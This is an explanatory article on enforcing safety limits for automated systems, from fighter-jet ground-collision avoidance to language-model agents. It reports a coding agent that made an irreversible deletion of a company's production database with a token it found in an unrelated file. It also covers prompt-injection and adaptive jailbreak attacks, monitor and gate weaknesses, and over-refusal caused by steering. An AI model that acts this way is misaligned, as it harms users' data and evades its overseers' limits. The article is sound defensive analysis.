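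The system waits so long because its designers gave it three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and an unexpected climb could spoil an attack or endanger a jet in close formation. Preventing collisions comes third, so "never hit the ground" is not a hard constraint here. The designers accepted that the system might fail to prevent some crashes in order to avoid interfering with the pilot.

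False activations also matter because pilots may stop trusting the system. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the algorithm having no nuisance activations. According to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers have adjusted the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers since 2010 to protect against more crashes while interrupting pilots less. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights "without a single failure", but gives no rate of false activations in service.

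By the testing bound, if those 1,670 pull-ups were independent and resembled real emergencies, they would show only that the system fails in fewer than about one emergency in 560. That bound is far above one in a billion, but the system has to work only when a pilot has already failed to avoid the ground. If pilots needed rescue once in 100,000 flight hours and the system failed in one rescue out of 560, there would be one crash in 56 million flight hours.

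The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. These totals depend on judging whether each aircraft would have crashed without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 cases as saves, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, considers only one definite. It also reports that in two F-16 rescues in 2020, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

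The laboratory says that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. F-16 pilots have still died in crashes since 2014. Air Combat Command investigated an April 2018 crash in which a pilot from the Thunderbirds display team blacked out during a manoeuvre and hit the ground without trying to eject. Its *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* describes a December 2020 crash that killed another pilot on a night flight after the jet's GPS degraded. Neither crash is evidence against Auto GCAS unless the jet had a working system, and Air Force Magazine reports that the Air Force first fitted it only to the Block 40 and 50 versions. But losing GPS could deprive the system of an input that its predictions depend on.

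The Air Force is still extending the automatic ground collision avoidance system, according to Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Researchers have also put barrier-function filters on an experimental F-16. Their paper, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), notes that run-time assurance can supervise both complex flight controllers and human pilots.

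### A production database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production data. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the deletion request, which took nine seconds.

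The agent's instructions told it never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. The agent sent its deletion request to Railway's programming interface (API) rather than through git, a tool for tracking versions of code. The instruction clearly implied that the agent shouldn't delete a database, but a gate that enforced the literal wording would have let the request through. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken this rule and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, much weaker than the record of the request itself.

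The token was the clearest point of failure. Crane had created it to manage web domains, but it allowed every operation in the account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts this. In it, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including some limited to one project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

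A token limited to the test environment would have stopped the deletion, but one limited to production might not have, because Abdelwahab describes limits on where these tokens work, not on which operations they allow. If Crane needed the token to manage production domains, only restricting it to domain operations would certainly have prevented the deletion.

A delay would also have helped, by giving the customer time to undo the deletion. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours for this reason, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Crane also called for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as approval by text message.

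A gate inside Cursor could have blocked commands containing `volumeDelete`, the name of the operation, but a script could hide that name, as it could hide "rm -rf". Railway's server is a better place for the check because every deletion request has to reach it.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars for which the rental companies had no bookings. Railway later recovered all the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane still didn't know whether that was possible.

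### Where steering or prompting is enough

Tone rarely needs a guarantee, because the user can edit an email draft that is too blunt before sending it. About 150 independent drafts without a complaint would show that the complaint rate is below 2%, which is good enough for most offices. A general tendency towards caution, such as asking before an unusual purchase, also rarely needs a guarantee, as long as failing to ask would do little harm.

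Engineers can also make an action safe enough for an imperfect agent by making it reversible. Now that Railway delays deletions, the owner can undo a mistaken deletion with a click if someone notices in time. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company with nobody at work over the weekend might not notice before the window closed.

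Strict enforcement can be the worse choice when violations do little harm. With the gate in *NOMOS*, the agent failed most of its Slack tasks even without an attack. If the worst outcome is a message in the wrong channel that someone can delete, many teams would reasonably prefer a steering vector or an instruction in the prompt.

Some important requirements, such as "Do not mislead the user," have no exact check. Suppose the payments assistant reports, "I sent the plumber's payment this morning," and leaves out that the bank rejected it an hour later. The report is true, but the user will believe that the plumber has the money. Whether a statement misleads depends on what the listener already believes and will infer from it, and no database holds that information.

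Bensalem and colleagues argue that developers can assess a language model's alignment with its user only probabilistically, because its behaviour varies from run to run. They regard learned safety as a complement to formal contracts. For honesty, engineers can enforce a few narrower rules exactly, such as requiring every balance the assistant quotes to match the ledger. These rules catch false figures but not selective omissions, so engineers have to rely on training, steering, prompting and fallible judges for the rest. If misleading statements are still too frequent for the stakes, engineers can reduce the harm they cause, for example by showing users the bank's own record before they approve a payment.

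## Combining steering with enforced limits

An agent that keeps hitting an enforced limit wastes time and fails tasks, so engineers have reason to combine enforcement with methods that make forbidden actions less likely. Recent systems do this in several ways, and their guarantees differ considerably depending on which part of the system enforces the limit and whether the limit applies to the agent's actions or only to its activations.

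### A barrier inside a language model

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts a barrier function inside a language model. Its method, BarrierSteer, calculates a new edit to the activations for each token instead of adding a fixed vector.

To learn the barrier, they attacked each model in nine ways with 320 kinds of harmful request, and a classifier labelled each response as safe or unsafe. They gave every token's activation at layer 20 the label of the whole response, which produced about 2.75 million examples per model. They then trained four small networks, b₁ to b₄, to give only non-negative outputs on safe activations and at least one negative output on unsafe ones. A smooth formula combines the four into a single barrier b that is never higher than the lowest of them, so if b ≥ 0, all four are non-negative.

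Let h be the activation at the current token, h_prev the activation at the previous token, and v = h − h_prev the movement between them. If any of the four networks gives a negative value, BarrierSteer finds the movement u that minimises

‖u − v‖² subject to ∇b(h)·u + αb(h) ≥ 0,

and replaces h with h_prev + u. The constraint is the barrier condition from the robot-arm filters, with the activation in place of the robot's position.

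With one constraint, the solution needs no search. Write g for ∇b(h). If v already meets the condition, u = v. Otherwise u should differ from v only along g, because a change at right angles to g makes the edit larger without affecting g·u. So u = v + λg, and the smallest sufficient λ makes the condition an equality:

g·(v + λg) + αb = 0, which gives λ = −(g·v + αb)/‖g‖².

For a two-dimensional example, let b(x, y) = y − x², so safe activations lie on or above a parabola. The previous activation was (0, 1), the current one is (1, 0), and α is 0.5.

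- The current activation is unsafe, since b = 0 − 1 = −1.
- The gradient there is g = (−2, 1), and the movement is v = (1, −1), so g·v = −3.
- The condition requires g·u to be at least 0.5, so λ = (3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7.
- The new movement is u = (1, −1) + 0.7 × (−2, 1) = (−0.4, −0.3).

The new activation is (−0.4, 0.7), where b = 0.7 − 0.16 = 0.54, which is safe.

A single correction doesn't always reach the safe side, because the condition requires only that an unsafe activation move back towards the boundary at a certain rate. If the previous activation had been (1, −2), the movement would be v = (0, 2) and g·v would be 2, which exceeds 0.5. The method would therefore change nothing, and the model would continue from (1, 0), where b is still −1.

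### Safety, usefulness and delay

The closest earlier method, SaP, also learns constraints on activations, but its constraints are linear. It uses up to 100 rounds of gradient descent to correct each flagged token. Tran and colleagues compared the two methods on 80 kinds of harmful request not used in training.

| Model | Standard attacks: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
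|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 63.3% | 24.8% |

*Share of attacks that succeeded, from Tran and colleagues. The standard figures average nine attack methods. The adaptive attack searches for prompts that work against the defended model.*

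BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of the standard attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. The steering strength α also matters more than the table suggests. The paper gives α = 0.01 for these results, but the figures for every model except Qwen match those it reports separately for α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than with no defence, and 61% of the time on Ministral.

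At the strengths in the table, BarrierSteer increased refusals of harmless prompts by at most 4 percentage points and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than 2 points. Qwen's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. It fell just as far at a tenth of the strength, so the cause may be how the experimenters applied the edits rather than the size of the edits. Stronger steering clearly increased refusals, and at α = 0.1 Qwen refused 60% of harmless prompts.

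The direct formula makes BarrierSteer much faster than SaP. Correcting a token took 2.4 milliseconds with BarrierSteer and 191 with SaP. Generating a whole set of responses took 39 seconds with BarrierSteer, 102 with SaP and 35 with neither. The difference was smaller over the whole set because many tokens needed no correction.

Another test used the learned barrier only to decide when to steer, then applied a fixed edit. Standard attacks on Gemma still succeeded 12.5% or 18.2% of the time, depending on the edit, so the method's separate correction for each token made a large difference.

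In the other, they trained a barrier for each of 14 categories of harm and merged them. This reduced harmful responses from Qwen from 22.8% to 0.9%. Linear barriers reduced them to 2.9%, so curved boundaries seem to help. But they used α = 1 throughout, and in the earlier tests that strength made Qwen refuse 77% of harmless prompts and cut its general knowledge score from 55.7% to 37.8%. Some of the reduction in harmful responses may have come from the model becoming less useful overall.

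### A guarantee about activations

Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the barrier condition, but they state that this does not guarantee safe text in the worst case. The boundary comes from a finite set of labelled responses and may be wrong for kinds of requests the set didn't include. The labels are also rough, since the harmless opening words of an unsafe response count as unsafe. Later layers still have to turn the corrected activation into a token, and they can produce unsafe text even if the activation is on the safe side of the boundary.

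Engineers could train a barrier for the payments assistant on activations that came before over-limit transfers. This might make such transfers rare, but the method would not add the 450 dollars on the invoice to the 100 already sent, so the assistant could break the limit even while the proof held.

A barrier inside a model can constrain actions instead. English and colleagues corrected a robot policy's plan during generation, requiring each point on the gripper's path to keep at least a fixed fraction of the previous point's clearance.

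### Reading attention to choose the obstacles

Engineers can also read the activations without changing them and use them to inform an external filter. A robot arm has to touch the object it is picking up, so a collision filter has to distinguish that object from obstacles. AEGIS gets this information from a vision-language model once, at the start of the task. *Your Model Already Knows* describes a filter called KNOWS that gets it from the robot policy at every step.

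KNOWS uses attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to a computation inside the network. The policy, π0.5, has many attention heads, each with its own weights. The researchers ran four episodes and chose the head that put the most weight on the object the arm was currently approaching. During a task, the system then works as follows:

1. A segmentation model finds each object in the camera image and updates its position.
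2. Software adds up the chosen head's attention to each object over recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't win just because of their size.
3. If one object leads clearly, the software treats it as the target and every other object as an obstacle. If none does, every object counts as an obstacle.
4. A barrier-function filter keeps the gripper away from the obstacles, or stops the arm if no action is safe.

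Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds because the policy already computes most of it. The whole process takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available for each step at 20 steps per second.

The researchers compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. They used the SafeLIBERO tasks and added obstacles that moved for 1.5 seconds and then stopped.

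| | Stationary: collision | Stationary: task success | Stationary: success without collision | Moving: collision | Moving: task success | Moving: success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82.3% | 56.4% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Position fixed at the start | 20.8% | 70.4% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 27.4% | 69.3% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

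*Share of episodes, averaged over four groups of tasks from the results in Your Model Already Knows.*

KNOWS did far better than the other filter with moving obstacles, but the other filter kept guarding the place where the obstacle had been, so any filter that tracked positions would probably have beaten it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the attention helped. A fairer test would give both filters the same tracking and let only one use attention to identify the target. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS had somewhat more collisions than the filter with privileged information, especially on long tasks.

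The guarantee comes from the external filter and covers only the gripper. The attention determines which objects the guarantee covers. If the chosen head attends to a glass while the arm reaches for a bowl, the software removes the glass from the list of obstacles, and the filter lets the gripper hit it. Treating every object as an obstacle when the attention is unclear reduces this risk, but the object with clearly the most attention can still be the wrong one.

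### Blocking a call and showing what is allowed

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" in a different sense. Its system blocks forbidden tool calls and guides the agent with text, without touching the model's activations.

The system stores the agent's tool calls and their results as database tables, and treats each new call as a proposed row. Rules can therefore refer to where a value came from. In one test, a user asks the agent to buy another T-shirt like one in the order history. During checkout, the agent opens an email containing instructions to buy diet pills as well. A rule requires any product added to the cart to match the T-shirt in the order history, so the system blocks the pills, even though the call itself looks like an ordinary purchase.

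The agent then receives the failed rule, along with a message such as "Buy shirt from order history" and the names of the tables it may use. It must write its next attempt as a database query that selects the product from those tables, and the system checks that query too. Soteria's agents could similarly recover from a block by looking for a permitted route in their plan.

Summers and colleagues tested three responses to a rule violation. They ran Qwen3 235B on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks with planted instructions, and kept the rules the same throughout.

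| Response to a violation | Change in task success compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 points |
| Block the call and say only that it broke a security rule | −10.5 points |
| Block the call and explain what is allowed | +6.5 points |

*Results from Summers and colleagues.*

Almost no attacks succeeded under any of the three conditions. Blocking stopped the attacks, and the explanation determined how much useful work the agent could still do. With the full explanation, the agent completed 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded. None of nine other defences matched both results.

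Results elsewhere were more mixed. Across four benchmarks, average attack success fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. On AgentDojo's office tasks, average task success across five models rose by 12.7 points, but it fell for Kimi K2.5, which had scored almost perfectly without the system. Summers and colleagues attribute the drop to overly strict rules.

The check on each call provides the guarantee, which is only as good as the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of them, with a separate set for each task. Some rules call a language model, for example to judge whether a file contains a password-like key. AgentDyn often puts an attacker's instruction in the same document as information the agent needs, so the system can't tell the two apart by where a value came from. In those cases it relies on a model to recognise the attack, so part of the 0% result depends on that model's judgment, which can be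 wrong.

### Predicting a violation

An agent may avoid a block if it is warned a few steps earlier. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) introduces a family of monitors called TRAC, one of which tries to predict and prevent violations.

TRAC uses rules written in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". After each step, a labeller identifies which relevant facts are now true, and software rewrites the rule to contain only what the agent still has to satisfy. Suppose the payments assistant may not pay an invoice until the user approves it. Once the user approves, the rule has no remaining requirements. If the assistant pays first, the rule becomes "false" and the monitor reports a violation.

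To predict trouble, the software samples several possible continuations from the model and counts how many would break a rule within three steps. If the share reaches a threshold, it does one of three things:

- **Resample:** draw five possible outputs and use the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Remind:** add the remaining part of the rule to the prompt in ordinary language.
- **Switch:** take the next action from a copy of the model whose prompt tells it only to obey the rules, not to do the task.

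Alamdari and colleagues tested these interventions on truck deliveries, cooking and simple science experiments, with 40 runs per method. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate, and the agents' rewards did not fall significantly. But the best intervention varied, so an engineer would have to test them on their own task.

TRAC's detection proof shows that if the labeller never makes a mistake, any violation the monitor reports is real. In a separate test, six language models acting as labellers were 98% or 99% accurate on the science tasks but only 77% to 79% accurate on the deliveries. Even a perfect labeller would not make the interventions reliable, because the replacement action runs without a final check.

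Sampling can also miss a danger. If 10% of continuations lead to a violation and the software draws five, all five will be free of violations 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The sampled continuations contain no new information from the environment, so the software can't use them to predict what the agent will do after an unexpected reply from the bank. Engineers who need a guarantee could put a gate after TRAC to enforce the rule. The early warnings would reduce how often the gate had to act.

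### A penalty in training and a projection at run time

Engineers can combine Lagrangian training with an action filter, so that the policy learns to satisfy a condition and the filter changes any action that would violate it. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) applies this method to robot arms. A conventional controller moves the arm, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning adds a limited correction to the torque at each joint.

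The condition uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If V keeps falling, the arm approaches its target. A neural network learns V in a form that guarantees it is positive away from the target. The requirement is

V̇ + αV ≤ 0,

which makes V shrink at least as fast as e^(−αt).

The training penalty applies to violations of this requirement, and at run time a projection corrects each torque command. For these arms, V̇ depends linearly on the torques τ, so the requirement has the form p·τ ≤ c, where p measures how strongly each torque affects V. The closest command that satisfies it is

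τ − max(0, p·τ − c) p/‖p‖².

This projection has the same geometry as the correction in BarrierSteer. For example, if p = (2, 1), c = 3 and the policy proposes τ = (2, 2), then p·τ is 6, which exceeds the limit c by 3. The projection subtracts 3/5 of p from τ, so the motors receive (0.8, 1.4).

The projection carries the guarantee, because the penalty limits only an average. It depends on several conditions:

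- Where p is zero, the torques can't affect V at that moment, so the arm's own motion must already be reducing V fast enough. Otherwise no command meets the requirement.
- As with camera errors in the barrier-function filters, the filter must tighten the requirement to allow for the largest error in its model of the arm. With the paper's cautious estimate of how steep V can be, a model error of 0.01 would tighten the requirement by 6.
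- The arm must stay within the region that the analysis covers.

Even when all of these hold, a falling V doesn't keep the arm away from a wall. The constants in the paper allow the arm's deviation from its target state to grow to about 316 times its starting size before it shrinks, although the actual growth is probably much smaller. To protect a wall, an engineer would have to add a barrier for it.

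On a simulated two-joint arm, the full system reduced tracking error by 41% with normal friction and 24% with heavy friction. Those figures measure accuracy, not how often the arm broke a limit. The filter was also active during training, so the policy could have learned to rely on it. Training with an override helped in the tilt experiments, but the Snake experiments showed the danger of removing a shield after training.

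### Steering before a gate

The simplest combination for a language model agent is to steer its activations while it writes a tool call and then check the call with a gate. Tran and colleagues tested steering without a gate, and Summers and colleagues tested blocking without activation steering. None of the studies described so far measured the two together on one benchmark, so the case for combining them is inferred from separate results.

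If the gate enforces the rule exactly, no violations get past it, so steering can only reduce how often the gate has to act. Suppose the payments assistant proposes an over-limit transfer in 10 of every 100 tasks, and half of the blocked tasks then fail. With the gate alone, five tasks fail. If steering reduces the number of blocked tasks to four, only two fail. But if steering also makes the assistant refuse four legitimate tasks, six tasks are lost in total, which is worse than using the gate alone. Hahm and colleagues saw much larger losses when they steered a web agent towards refusal.

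Better explanations after a block further reduce the possible benefit of steering. If the assistant recovers from nine blocks in ten, the gate alone causes one task in 100 to fail, and steering can prevent only some of those failures. Engineers should therefore usually improve the gate's messages first. This is also the only option for companies that use a commercial model without access to its activations.

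Steering helps more when the gate can make mistakes. Suppose a judge misses 17% of emails that contain personal data, and the assistant writes 10 such emails in 100 tasks. On average, 1.7 get through. If steering cuts the number written to four, the same miss rate would let through about 0.7. But steering may mostly prevent the obvious violations, which the judge would have caught anyway. If the judge misses 40% of the four that remain, 1.6 still get through, barely fewer than without steering. Because steering can change which violations remain, engineers would have to recalibrate the judge's threshold on violations from the steered agent.

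Steering might also help with actions that the gate doesn't detect, such as a payment split between the plumber's two accounts. A general tendency to ask before making unusual payments could prevent some of these. This wouldn't be guaranteed, though, and the vector would need testing on exactly such cases.

A useful experiment would run the same tasks with neither method, with steering alone, with the gate alone and with both. It would need several measurements:

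- **Interventions per task:** the number of calls the gate blocks, with and without steering. A fall shows that the agent is trying fewer forbidden actions, provided that it still attempts the tasks.
- **Task success:** the share of legitimate tasks completed. This includes both the tasks that steering saves and the ones it makes the agent refuse.
- **Violations with the gate removed:** the share of tasks with a violation when only steering is active. This shows how much protection is left if the gate fails or an action bypasses it. It requires separate runs, because a block changes what the agent does next.
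- **Recovery after a block:** the share of blocked tasks that the agent still completes. A vector for caution might make the agent give up when it could have tried a permitted action.

The experimenters should choose the steering strength on other tasks and measure violations with rules written separately from the gate's. They should also test a random vector of the same size as the steering vector, since random edits changed behaviour in the Sokoban experiments.

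Small benchmarks could detect only some of these effects. If each condition used different tasks, an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant drop in blocked tasks from 10% to 4% would require about 280 tasks per condition. The same chance of detecting a rise in task success from 60% to 63% would require about 4,100 per condition. Using the same tasks in each condition would reduce these numbers, but 50 airline conversations would still be far too few to detect the three-point gain in task success.
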